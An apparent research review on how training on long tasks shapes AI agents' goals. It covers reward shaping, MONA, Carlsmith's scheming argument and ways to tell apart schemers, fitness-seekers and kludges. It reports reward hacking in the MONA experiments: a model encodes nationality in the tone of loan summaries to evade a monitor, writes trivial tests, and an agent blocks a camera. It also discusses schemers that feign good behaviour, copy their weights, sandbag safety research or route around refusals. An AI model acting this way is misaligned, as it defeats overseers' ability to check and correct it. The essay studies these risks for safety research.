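If an agent finds a password that raises its chance of success from 20% to 40%, the ratio of the new chance to the old one is 2. A second password that leaves the chance at 40% has a ratio of 1 and gets no credit. If accurate, this measure should weaken the spillover from useful acquisitions to useless ones, because it distinguishes them as soon as they happen.

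*Self-Credit* (2026) relies more on the model's own judgment. During a long task, the model writes summaries of what it has done and cites the turns it considers critical. The algorithm compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, and reinforces some of them more than others. The method outperformed the strongest alternatives on difficult search and research tasks. Its effect on goals would depend on what the model tends to cite. A model that always cited gaining access as critical might get extra reinforcement for gaining access. The comparison would limit this if the failed attempts had gained access too.

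Another group of methods trains a separate model to score each step. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) mentions a model that scores an agent's actions by how promising they are and how much progress they make towards the goal. Researchers who use these methods are rewarding intermediate results on purpose, as others did with much simpler agents in the 1990s.

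### Rewarding progress on purpose

Adding rewards for progress is called reward shaping, and it can produce unintended behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen's university slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a smaller version of the problem. A cyclist loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The trainer adds a bonus of 3 points for each step in the right direction. Going one step forward and one step back now earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so the cyclist can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

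Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that a bonus must take to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), which is a rough guess at how promising it is. For moving from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses by the same rule when it moves back. Over a whole episode nearly all these terms cancel. If the potential at the end is zero, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't affect that. Writing Q(s, a) for the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s, the new values are

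Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The bonus subtracts the same amount from every action available in a state, so the best action is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is harmless too.)

For the delivery robot, the developers might set the potential at 0.2 with a charged battery and 0 with a flat one. Ignoring the discount, charging the battery adds 0.2 to the reward and running it down subtracts 0.2. If the robot finishes the episode with a full battery, the 0.2 is subtracted then, because the potential at the end is zero. A plain bonus of 0.2 for each visit to a charging point would never be subtracted, so a robot that could drain its battery quickly might keep draining and recharging it to collect the bonus.

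The best potential would be the true value of each state, because the values left to learn would then all be zero and, as Klassen points out, learning is easy. A bad potential does no permanent harm. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential-based bonus produces the same updates as starting from different value estimates, so the bonus acts as a first guess that experience replaces.

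So developers can reward an intermediate result without making it worthwhile for its own sake. However, the theorem concerns the best policies in the training environment, and a network may learn something else that does equally well there. If a full battery always came before a delivery, a robot trained with a perfect potential could still have learned to want full batteries, even though the theorem guarantees that the bonus gave it no incentive to.

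### Internal rewards for limited agents

Singh and three colleagues asked whether designers should sometimes reward an agent for something other than the designers' own goal. Most research treats the designer's measure of success and the reward that the agent learns from as the same thing. The researchers separated the two, then searched for the reward that produced the best results by the designer's measure.

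In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. A worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square. The designer scores the bird by how many worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, without any limit on how far ahead it looks. But the model treats what the bird can observe at this moment as everything there is to know, so it has no record of which corridors the bird has just searched. The researchers allowed two ingredients in the internal reward. One was for eating. The other, for taking an action that the bird had not taken recently from its present square, was

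1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since it last did so. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9.

| Internal reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.51 |
| Eating only | 1.086 |
| Eating (weight 0.147) and neglected actions (weight 0.989) | 408.70 |

These are averages over 200 sequences of worm positions. A bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because its model predicted food wherever it had found food before, and it got stuck there. The bird with the best internal reward had the same faulty model, but it was also rewarded for neglected actions, which kept it searching the corridors. This result shows that an internal reward can make up for a poor model of the world. It provides no evidence about longer tasks, because the researchers didn't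 vary the bird's lifetime or planning depth in this experiment.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, did vary the planning depth. They used the same corridors but let the bird see the worm and plan between zero and nine steps ahead. With no planning, the internal reward made no difference because the bird moved at random. With eight steps or more, the bird could always plan its way to the worm, so rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward. In between, the extra reward for neglected actions helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two more steps of planning.

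An earlier experiment rewarded an intermediate result that looks more like a resource. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) placed food in one corner of a small grid and water in another, and gave each agent a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The designer's measure counted only eating, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 internal rewards they tried, every one that beat the best reward based on eating alone also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some rewards favoured not being thirsty so strongly that the agents drank enough but ate little.

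In these experiments the researchers chose the internal reward by trying thousands of candidates. Ordinary training doesn't carry out this search, because it keeps the reward function fixed and adjusts the policy. It might do something similar if a network contained several competing motives, and those that led a short-sighted policy to useful resources gained influence. Evolution is more like the researchers' search. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that an animal that understood the world perfectly would do best to want only descendants, while an animal with an imperfect understanding does better to value food and sex directly.

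On this account, making a means rewarding in itself helps because agents have limited foresight, so it should help less as they get better at planning. This is only partly reassuring about very capable systems. Planning eight steps ahead was enough to foresee everything that mattered in the corridors, but nobody can foresee everything that matters in a year of running a company. A preference that was useful early in training, when the policy planned badly, might also persist after the policy improves, provided that it reduces reward only slightly.

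Another of the group's experiments suggests which means might come to be valued for themselves. Agents had to find food inside boxes, which stood in different corners from one agent's world to the next. The best internal reward made opening a box more attractive than doing nothing, because opening boxes was useful in every world. It left each agent to learn where its own boxes were. The search for the best reward had built in whatever stayed useful across environments. In office work, that would include money and information.

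### Scoring a task before its consequences are known

So far, we have assumed that the final score is correct, even if it comes late. Many long tasks can't be scored both quickly and correctly. It may take ten years to find out whether a factory is in the right place, and a developer who wants to train an agent on thousands of such decisions has to score them sooner. The score then depends on things people can check early, such as the first quarter's sales or an expert's opinion of the plan.

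An agent trained on first-quarter sales learns to produce first-quarter sales, even if its designers want a later result. This is reward misspecification, and an accurate value estimate makes it worse by helping the agent find whatever raises the faulty score. Waiting for the later result would avoid this mistake, but it would also give the agent time to influence how people measure that result.

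In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) give several reasons why longer tasks are harder to oversee. The agent has more possible courses of action, can reach situations unfamiliar to its overseers, and can use early steps to interfere with the evaluation of later ones. The paper focuses on reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone, so an overseer who checks the steps one by one may see nothing wrong.

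Their proposal, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes how far ahead the training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action at step i by

rᵢ + γ rᵢ₊₁ + γ² rᵢ₊₂ + …

and MONA judges it by

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is an overseer's opinion, given at the time, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The episode may be just as long as before. What MONA shortens is the optimisation horizon, the number of later steps whose rewards can strengthen an earlier action. The agent may still learn long plans, but only because an overseer thought each step looked promising. It has no incentive from training to prepare the ground for later rewards.

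### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards at each step. The first two settings used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps per episode.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests and then the software to be tested. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The software's score was the share of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then software that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a set of good tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. The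 researchers ran each training method ten times. To leave room for improvement, they had told the model to act as a bad programmer, and they think this affected what it learned in subtle ways.

In the second setting, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

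The ordinary model soon stopped triggering the monitor, but it still scored higher than was possible without information about nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher, whom the data favoured, it described a small loan and a stable job. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same income left an extremely low margin and needed careful consideration. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and swapping nationalities made little difference to its decisions.

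Both hacks began with a step that earned the model nothing extra at the time. An easy test scored no better than a demanding one, and a gloomy summary no better than a cheerful one. Later reward made these steps valuable, just as deliveries made charging valuable. When the researchers removed the connection between these steps and later reward, the model stopped learning to take them.

The third setting allowed longer sequences and a more direct test of the optimisation horizon. An agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push both in and be rewarded twice.

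In this same task, the researchers varied only the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which the agent was optimised. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. With a long horizon, it blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor judgement, the one-step agent became less reliable, and doing the task well required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, an agent with an intermediate horizon did the task without blocking the camera.

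This is good evidence that a longer optimisation horizon can produce unwanted intermediate steps when the reward is faulty. It isn't evidence that long tasks cause goal misgeneralisation, because the camera agent did exactly what its reward function rewarded. The agent also came from a method that calculates the best actions for each state, so there was no network that could generalise wrongly.

### What approval costs

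An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. This can be an advantage when the score is faulty, as in the programming task, but it is a loss when the score is right. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

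The overseer must also base approval on a prediction, not on the result of playing out the rest of the task. The researchers tried playing out the loan applications, using a frozen copy of the model to make the final decision, and the model learned to sway the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries. Asking better forecasters has a similar weakness. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, leading the overseer to approve of the trick without understanding it.

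MONA does not prevent problems within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write software that looked up the expected answers to its tests. The overseer therefore has to choose steps that are small enough to judge and too small for any one of them to do serious harm. Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model might already have long-term aims from other parts of its training and pursue them anyway.

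Approval resembles the potential of Ng and colleagues, since both are guesses about how promising a state is. In ordinary training, later rewards gradually correct a bad potential, but in MONA no later reward reaches the earlier action, so the agent keeps learning from the overseer's mistake for as long as the overseer makes it.

MONA should prevent an agent from learning to gather money for some distant purpose that its overseers haven't understood. But an overseer who thinks extra funds, contacts and passwords are generally useful will approve when the agent obtains them, and that approval rewards the agent immediately, whether or not the task turns out to need them. To avoid teaching the agent to accumulate resources it doesn't need, the overseer would have to judge how much the task requires at the time of each acquisition, when that is hardest to know.

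## Whether goals learned on short tasks extend to long ones

Developers need to score many training episodes, so most episodes are short, but the goals that worry people would take years to pursue. If no training episode has covered managing a company's money over ten years, an agent that cared about results over that period would be extending something it learned on much shorter tasks.

### Goals made of concepts

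Richard Ngo, the first author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, suggested in an earlier essay, *AGI safety from first principles*, how goals learned on short tasks could extend to long ones. He doesn't expect training tasks to match the scale or duration of everything developers want done, so training won't select directly for long-term goals. But he argues that an agent's goals are made up of concepts it has, and if those concepts carry over to new circumstances, so do the goals. An agent that learned to want certain objects in a simulation might want their counterparts in the much larger real world.

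The goal might also be open-ended from the start. Ngo suggests that an agent that always earned reward by accumulating resources might adopt the goal of "amassing as many resources as possible". This goal doesn't refer to the training environment or its time limit. An agent pursuing it in a small simulation might collect a few dozen coins, but the same goal would apply to far more resources if the agent had a bank account and an internet connection.

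Ngo's main evidence is that many people try to influence the whole world, although evolution never selected anyone for caring about events on the other side of it. But he cautions that goals with a short reach can also add up to very large effects. Humanity took over the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead, because many individuals each tried to gain a little more influence.

Carlsmith (2023) makes a related argument about simplicity in *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He points out that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that gets five minutes for each maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal need not end when the five minutes are up. To add a time limit, training would have to produce a goal that gives no weight to anything after the deadline. If training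 favours simple solutions, it may leave the limit out.

It isn't clear how much simpler a goal is without a time limit. A delivery robot with twenty minutes for each parcel already has to keep track of the time, so including a deadline in its goal might add little complexity. Many goals also end without a deadline, as delivering a parcel does once it reaches the right address. The simplicity argument works better for goals like making money, which no amount would complete.

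### Concepts that come with a context

In the comments on Ngo's essay, a reader raised a thought experiment in which an AI system, told to settle a mathematical conjecture, turns the solar system into a computer. Ngo replied that this ignores the question of what it means to give a system a goal. If developers reward a system for solving maths problems, and the system can only think about them, it may learn to solve problems by thinking rather than by any means possible.

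He went on to argue that concepts come with a context. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table has in mind a particular cup, a particular table and the usual ways of moving one to the other. If they first had to achieve world peace, they would give up, and this wouldn't be because they had especially safe values. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make it slightly more likely that at least one arrives, but most people don't think of their goal as maximising the probability of coffee.

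Ngo calls a goal large-scale if the agent pursues it regardless of this ordinary context. Some people have such goals. Between large-scale and bounded goals, he was "pretty uncertain which one will happen by default" in AI systems, but he conceded that bounded goals seemed more natural for a task such as managing one particular factory. An agent could understand how money works all over the world and still want only enough for the factory.

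Another commenter thought the two mathematical systems might have the same goal and differ only in how agentic they are, since one considers larger and more varied plans. If so, training a system to plan better could make it dangerous even if its goal stayed the same. The coffee example counts against this, because people who can plan on a large scale don't do so to get a coffee.

### Where an episode really ends

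Whether a goal extends beyond the episode depends on where the episode ends. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The first is whatever unit the developers find natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The second, which he calls the incentivised episode, is the period over which an action's consequences can affect the training updates. If that period is ten minutes, training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything that happens later.

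Suppose that each day an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and that the developers call each day an episode. Carlsmith describes experiments on this problem by David Krueger and colleagues. Simple agents trained with policy gradients learned to take the 1, because each day's update depended only on that day's reward, and taking always earned 1 more than giving.

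Agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, sometimes learned to give about 90% of the time. According to Carlsmith, an agent that usually gives also usually starts the day with a gift of 10, so its estimate of the reward for giving includes a gift that came from giving the day before. The developers had set the algorithm to ignore later days, but it still reinforced a choice that benefits those days.

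Choosing between whole agents can have the same effect. If developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the final game, they favour agents that sacrifice earlier games to prepare for the last. Carlsmith expects this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from ordinary updates. Still, developers have to examine the training algorithm, and preferably test it, to learn how far ahead it rewards a model for planning.

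### How a goal could outlast training

A model may learn a goal that extends beyond the incentivised episode before it has what Carlsmith calls situational awareness, which includes understanding how its developers train it. For example, a model rewarded for getting gold coins might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. Because it doesn't know that other episodes exist, this goal works as well in training as wanting coins only in the current episode.

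The same thing could happen later, after a model already understands its training. A scientific assistant might go on doing its job while its goals slowly turned into a desire to understand as much of the universe as it could. Either model might then please its developers for now, so that they wouldn't correct its goal before it could pursue it.

Carlsmith also considers whether training could make a model's goal longer-term because doing so would lead to this strategic good behaviour. Suppose a model's curiosity lasts only for the episode and sometimes distracts it from its work. If the curiosity extended over years, the model would have a reason to score well now and satisfy its curiosity later, so it would earn more reward. But training changes a network in small steps, and each step has to help. Making the curiosity last slightly longer may give the model no reason to behave strategically.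 Carlsmith compares this to the case of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and who wouldn't become devoted to the distant future after any tiny change to his brain. Carlsmith doesn't rule the process out, because people have often been wrong about what many small steps can achieve, as with the evolution of the eye.

A model may also start with a jumble of impulses and settle on a long-term goal when it reflects on what it wants. Some people have adopted very long-term goals after studying ethics. Carlsmith is sceptical of relying on this comparison because many people never reflect this way, and many who do still choose short-term goals. He worries that AI safety researchers who care about the far future may assume that any rational mind would eventually agree with them.

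The model's sense of time also complicates the question. Training might teach an office agent to finish within 100 clicks, but those clicks could be spread over months if the user takes a week to answer each question. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty about time makes it more likely that a model's goals will extend beyond the episode.

### Why training may push back

Training penalises any goal that makes a model sacrifice reward within the episode. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem but uses them to write to the world asking somebody to solve it in the next century, because it calculates that this is more likely to succeed than working on the problem. That model would get no marks, and even one that merely thinks about the distant future wastes some effort on results that can't affect its score.

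Developers can also deliberately create situations in which a short-term and a long-term goal lead to different choices. They could offer the coin-collecting model one coin now or five coins after the episode ends, and reward only the coins it collects during the episode. A model that wants coins over all time would choose the five and score 0, while a model that wants coins only in this episode would choose the one and score 1.

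This works best before the model understands its training. Once it does, a model that wants coins forever might take the single coin to avoid correction, and its record would match that of a model with a short-term goal.

Most training also gives an agent little feedback on saving for later. If the environment resets after each episode, whatever the agent has saved disappears. An agent that gives up reward to save will learn to stop, but training doesn't discourage saving unspent money in the last second, because doing so doesn't reduce reward.

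### Training on long tasks deliberately

Developers could make the episodes longer. An agent whose score depends on results a month away has to take those results into account. But the episode still ends after a month, and Carlsmith notes that no training on Earth can directly penalise a model for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion. The basic argument against expecting goals that extend beyond the episode therefore applies to long episodes as much as short ones.

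Even so, he thinks long episodes make such goals at least somewhat more likely. The model gets used to thinking about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, so less has to change before it starts to care about results after the deadline. He also suspects that a model trained to care about the next month is more likely to drop the time limit than one trained to care about the next five minutes, but admits that he can't justify this. Simplicity doesn't obviously explain the difference, since "a month" isn't clearly a more complex limit than "five minutes".

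Some results, such as next year's profit, arrive too late to score during training, so a developer can instead reward actions that seem likely to lead to them. If the developer judges these actions well enough, the model's best policy may be to aim for next year's profit directly. Carlsmith observes that this would be a kind of intentional goal misgeneralisation, because the reward depends only on the developer's immediate opinion, while the developer hopes the model will care about a later result.

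Opinions are less exact than results, so a developer might be unable to tell a plan for profit in three years from one that also does a lot of harm, and would reward both. The same risk applies to MONA, where the overseer's approval is an opinion about the rest of the task. A model could learn to care about the later results of the task for their own sake.

We often want AI systems to care about distant results. For example, developers want a chatbot to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. But many valuable long-term projects may not need a system with long-term goals. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI system that cares only about immediate approval could propose each step, provided that the user can recognise a good one.

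Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than humans, trained on varied, long, real-world tasks, would perform well in training partly to gain power later. He thinks training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk. His estimate depends on much more than how far ahead the model's goals extend, since the model would also have to understand its training and conclude that good behaviour was the best route to power.

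### What a capable agent must be able to predict

A goal that extends over years has little effect on an agent's behavior if the agent can't foresee how its actions will affect the result. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its network's design or training.

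In the paper's model, the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent can observe all of it. The agent chooses actions to achieve a given goal, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must complete in order. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

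The proof recovers the agent's knowledge from its choices alone. Suppose a delivery robot sometimes slips when it crosses an icy yard. A researcher asks it to cross a hundred times and lets it commit at the start to slipping either at most 20 times or more than 20. A competent robot will pick the more likely result. The researcher can estimate how often the robot slips by changing the number 20 and noting where its choice switches. Repeating this for other actions gives a model of the whole environment.

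If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at a depth of 11 and at most 0.024 at a depth of 1,001. An agent that can handle longer sequences must therefore encode more accurate predictions. But the group also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals concerning only the next state even when nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

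Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can't fully observe and to less general agents.

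An agent that can predict the result of a single step can make much longer plans by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. It could therefore learn much of what it needs to plan long tasks from short ones, although small errors would add up.

But the researcher supplies each goal as an instruction, and the theorem doesn't address what the agent would pursue without one. Accurate predictions could help with a plan to enrich the agent's owner or one to enrich the agent itself. Richens and colleagues add that they proved only that the policy encodes such a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The result supports one of Ngo and colleagues' three conditions for a learned goal, the one about predicting the results of actions, but it doesn't show which outcomes the agent favours.

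### Steady errors or a hot mess

An agent that pursued a wrong goal for years would have to keep aiming at the same thing. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) examines whether language models' mistakes show this kind of consistency or differ each time.

They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The paper defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are entirely inconsistent scores 1.

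Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly 40% of the time. When the first model is wrong, it always gives the same wrong answer, while the second spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. Using squared error, one of the versions of the measure the researchers tried, the first model's incoherence is 0.4 and the second's is 0.6, although they are equally accurate.

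The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open models from the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about the model's own attitudes to things such as being disconnected. For the software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

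In all these settings, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question by median length. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although about as accurate. But a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so long reasoning may be partly a symptom of incoherence rather than its cause.

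Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

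They infer that future AI failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes further than the experiments justify. Incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even as bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2, incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, although total error falls by 70%.

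A more serious difficulty is that goal misgeneralisation shows up only in situations where the learned goal and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, and the researchers didn't choose their questions to test such situations. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have shown very little bias before Koch and colleagues moved the coin.

An agent's actions could also vary a great deal while its goal stayed the same, for example if it tried to get money by fraud on one attempt and by begging on another. Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently in nearly every attempt, but different answers might express the same attitude. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias isn't well defined for open-ended questions like this, because they have no correct answer to compare with.

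The networks in the imitation experiment were also at a disadvantage because they learned from the program's trajectories, which gave them little practice at recovering from the kinds of mistakes they made. Reinforcement learning provides that practice by letting an agent make its own mistakes and rewarding it for recovering. In the study, averaging several attempts by o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged, without changing the bias. An agent usually can't undo its actions in the world and try again, but it can check its work before acting.

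Hägele and colleagues expect that if a training objective is wrong, bias will come to dominate as models improve, because better models will pursue that objective more reliably. Their results therefore give developers no reason to worry less about reward misspecification, but they do weaken the assumption that a model that makes mistakes on a long task must have a goal of its own.

### How long a task AI agents can complete

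METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of the tasks AI agents can complete without help in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

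METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), summarising coverage of the update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. For most tasks in the new set, the time a person would take is an estimate.

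A time horizon is not a simple measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

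Agents also do worse when nobody can check the result automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. Faisal cites the writer Ramez Naam's analysis of internal company data on real work. At a success rate of 80%, Naam found time horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times higher for Google and 41 times higher for OpenAI.

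Even with these reservations, agents' success on week-long tasks counts against the idea that long work must become muddled. Suppose that each minute of a human's work contains one step the agent has to get right, and that it can't recover from a mistake. To succeed half the time at a 110-minute task, it can get about one step in 160 wrong. For a 40-hour week, it can get only about one in 3,500 wrong. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so their true error rates are different, but they now either make far fewer errors or correct them much better.

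The length of a task doesn't show how far into the future an agent's goal extends. METR measures a task by how long a person would need to do it, and an agent may finish a week's work in an afternoon. An agent that spends that afternoon rewriting an accounting program may have no further goal once the program works. Another agent might spend one minute booking a train ticket as part of a ten-year plan. METR's test would give the first agent a longer time horizon, although its goal ends sooner.

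When agents get better at long tasks, developers can train them on longer jobs and have more reason to do so, which can indirectly affect the agents' goals. But to measure how far into the future a goal extends, researchers would have to see what an agent gives up for results that come after its task. For example, they could tell an agent that its accounting job ends on Friday, then let it choose between finishing the work well and keeping its access to the company's servers the following week.

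## Other goals that would fit the same training

An agent that skimps on its last accounting job to keep its access to the company's servers might want that access as an end in itself. It might also have a ten-year project that needs servers, expect a better score for staying connected, or have a habit of renewing its passwords. An agent with any of these motives could have the same training record as one that only wanted to do the accounts.

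### Five candidates

The agent that books server time for a laboratory could have earned top marks in training, all of them correct, while having any of several goals. It might want finished jobs, as the laboratory does. It might also value server time, money and passwords as final goals. It might instead care about something unrelated, such as finding as many prime numbers as possible over the next century, and do good work so that the developers keep it running until it can start. It might want high scores, or want the developers to choose it for release. Or it might have no overall aim, only a set of small motives that each apply in one kind of situation, such as renewing a booking when the calendar shows that it is about to run out.

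Three changes after training would help to tell these agents apart.

| What the agent wants | Extra server time stops helping with the job | Nobody scores its work any more | Every booking needs a person's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory intended | Stops booking it | Works as before | Asks, and accepts a refusal |
| Resources for their own sake, as well as finished jobs | Keeps booking it | Books more, because waste no longer costs it marks | Asks, but may look for a way round a refusal |
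| Some other long-term goal | Books it only if it would help with that goal | Turns to that goal once this seems safe | Asks for as long as it needs people's trust |
| High scores, or release | Books it only if that would score well | Hard to predict | Asks if asking scores well |
| A patchwork of small motives | Depends on which motives the situation triggers | Carries on as before in familiar situations | Asks where training taught it to ask |

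These predictions assume that the agent has one kind of motive and understands its situation. For example, an agent that values resources but does not know that anyone scores it would not change its behaviour when the scoring stops.

The permission test is probably the least informative, since all five agents may ask permission when somebody is watching. The developers could learn more by refusing some harmless requests and checking whether the agent gets the same thing another way. Making server time useless for the assigned task is a better test, but the agent that wants prime numbers would keep booking it, as would the one that wants resources for their own sake. To tell these two apart, the developers would have to offer something that can't help find primes, such as a meeting room. They don't know that one agent wants primes, so they would have to try many kinds of resource.

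### Three classes of motive

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sorts motives by their place in a chain of causes. An agent's actions affect its reward, its reward affects how much influence the computations behind those actions will have in the released system, and that influence affects what happens in the world afterwards. In this model, training favours a motive to the extent that acting on it increases the motive's influence in the released system.

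Three classes of motive can fit the same training as well as possible. Fitness-seekers aim for influence in the released system, or for something that leads directly to it, such as reward. Schemers aim for something that influence would help them achieve, such as a great many paperclips in the long run, so they seek influence as a means. A kludge combines several motives whose aims lead to influence less directly, such as a programming agent's wishes to pass tests and to please the grader. It can do as well as the other two if each motive has the right weight.

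A desire for resources could belong to either of two classes. Gathering resources within a programming task comes before reward, so it could be one part of a kludge. Long-term power comes after release, so an agent that wanted it for its own sake would be a schemer by the essay's definition, even if it had no plans to use it. The difference matters a great deal because the first motive might never apply outside programming tasks. The six-step argument implies some general tendency to gather resources, but it doesn't show how widely that tendency would apply.

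Whether training strengthens a motive can also depend on the agent's abilities. An agent that wants a high number in the log files will pass its tests if that is the only way it knows to raise the number. If it learns to edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, training will stop strengthening the motive.

Schemers have a similar weakness. They want influence only as a means to their goal, so they would give some of it up for a better way to reach that goal. For example, a schemer might copy its weights to another computer, make a deal with its developers or deliberately do poor safety research. It might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity, and the developers would then retrain it.

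When faulty scoring rewards disobedience, developers can sometimes change the instructions to match the scores. If they tell the agent during training that a shortcut is acceptable, an obedient agent can take it and score as well as a disobedient one.

All three classes can behave identically in training, but separating them helps predict what happens later. A kludge tuned to familiar tasks is unlikely to come up with an unprecedented strategy. A capable agent that wanted reward would look for new ways to get it, and a schemer would try to gain long-term power.

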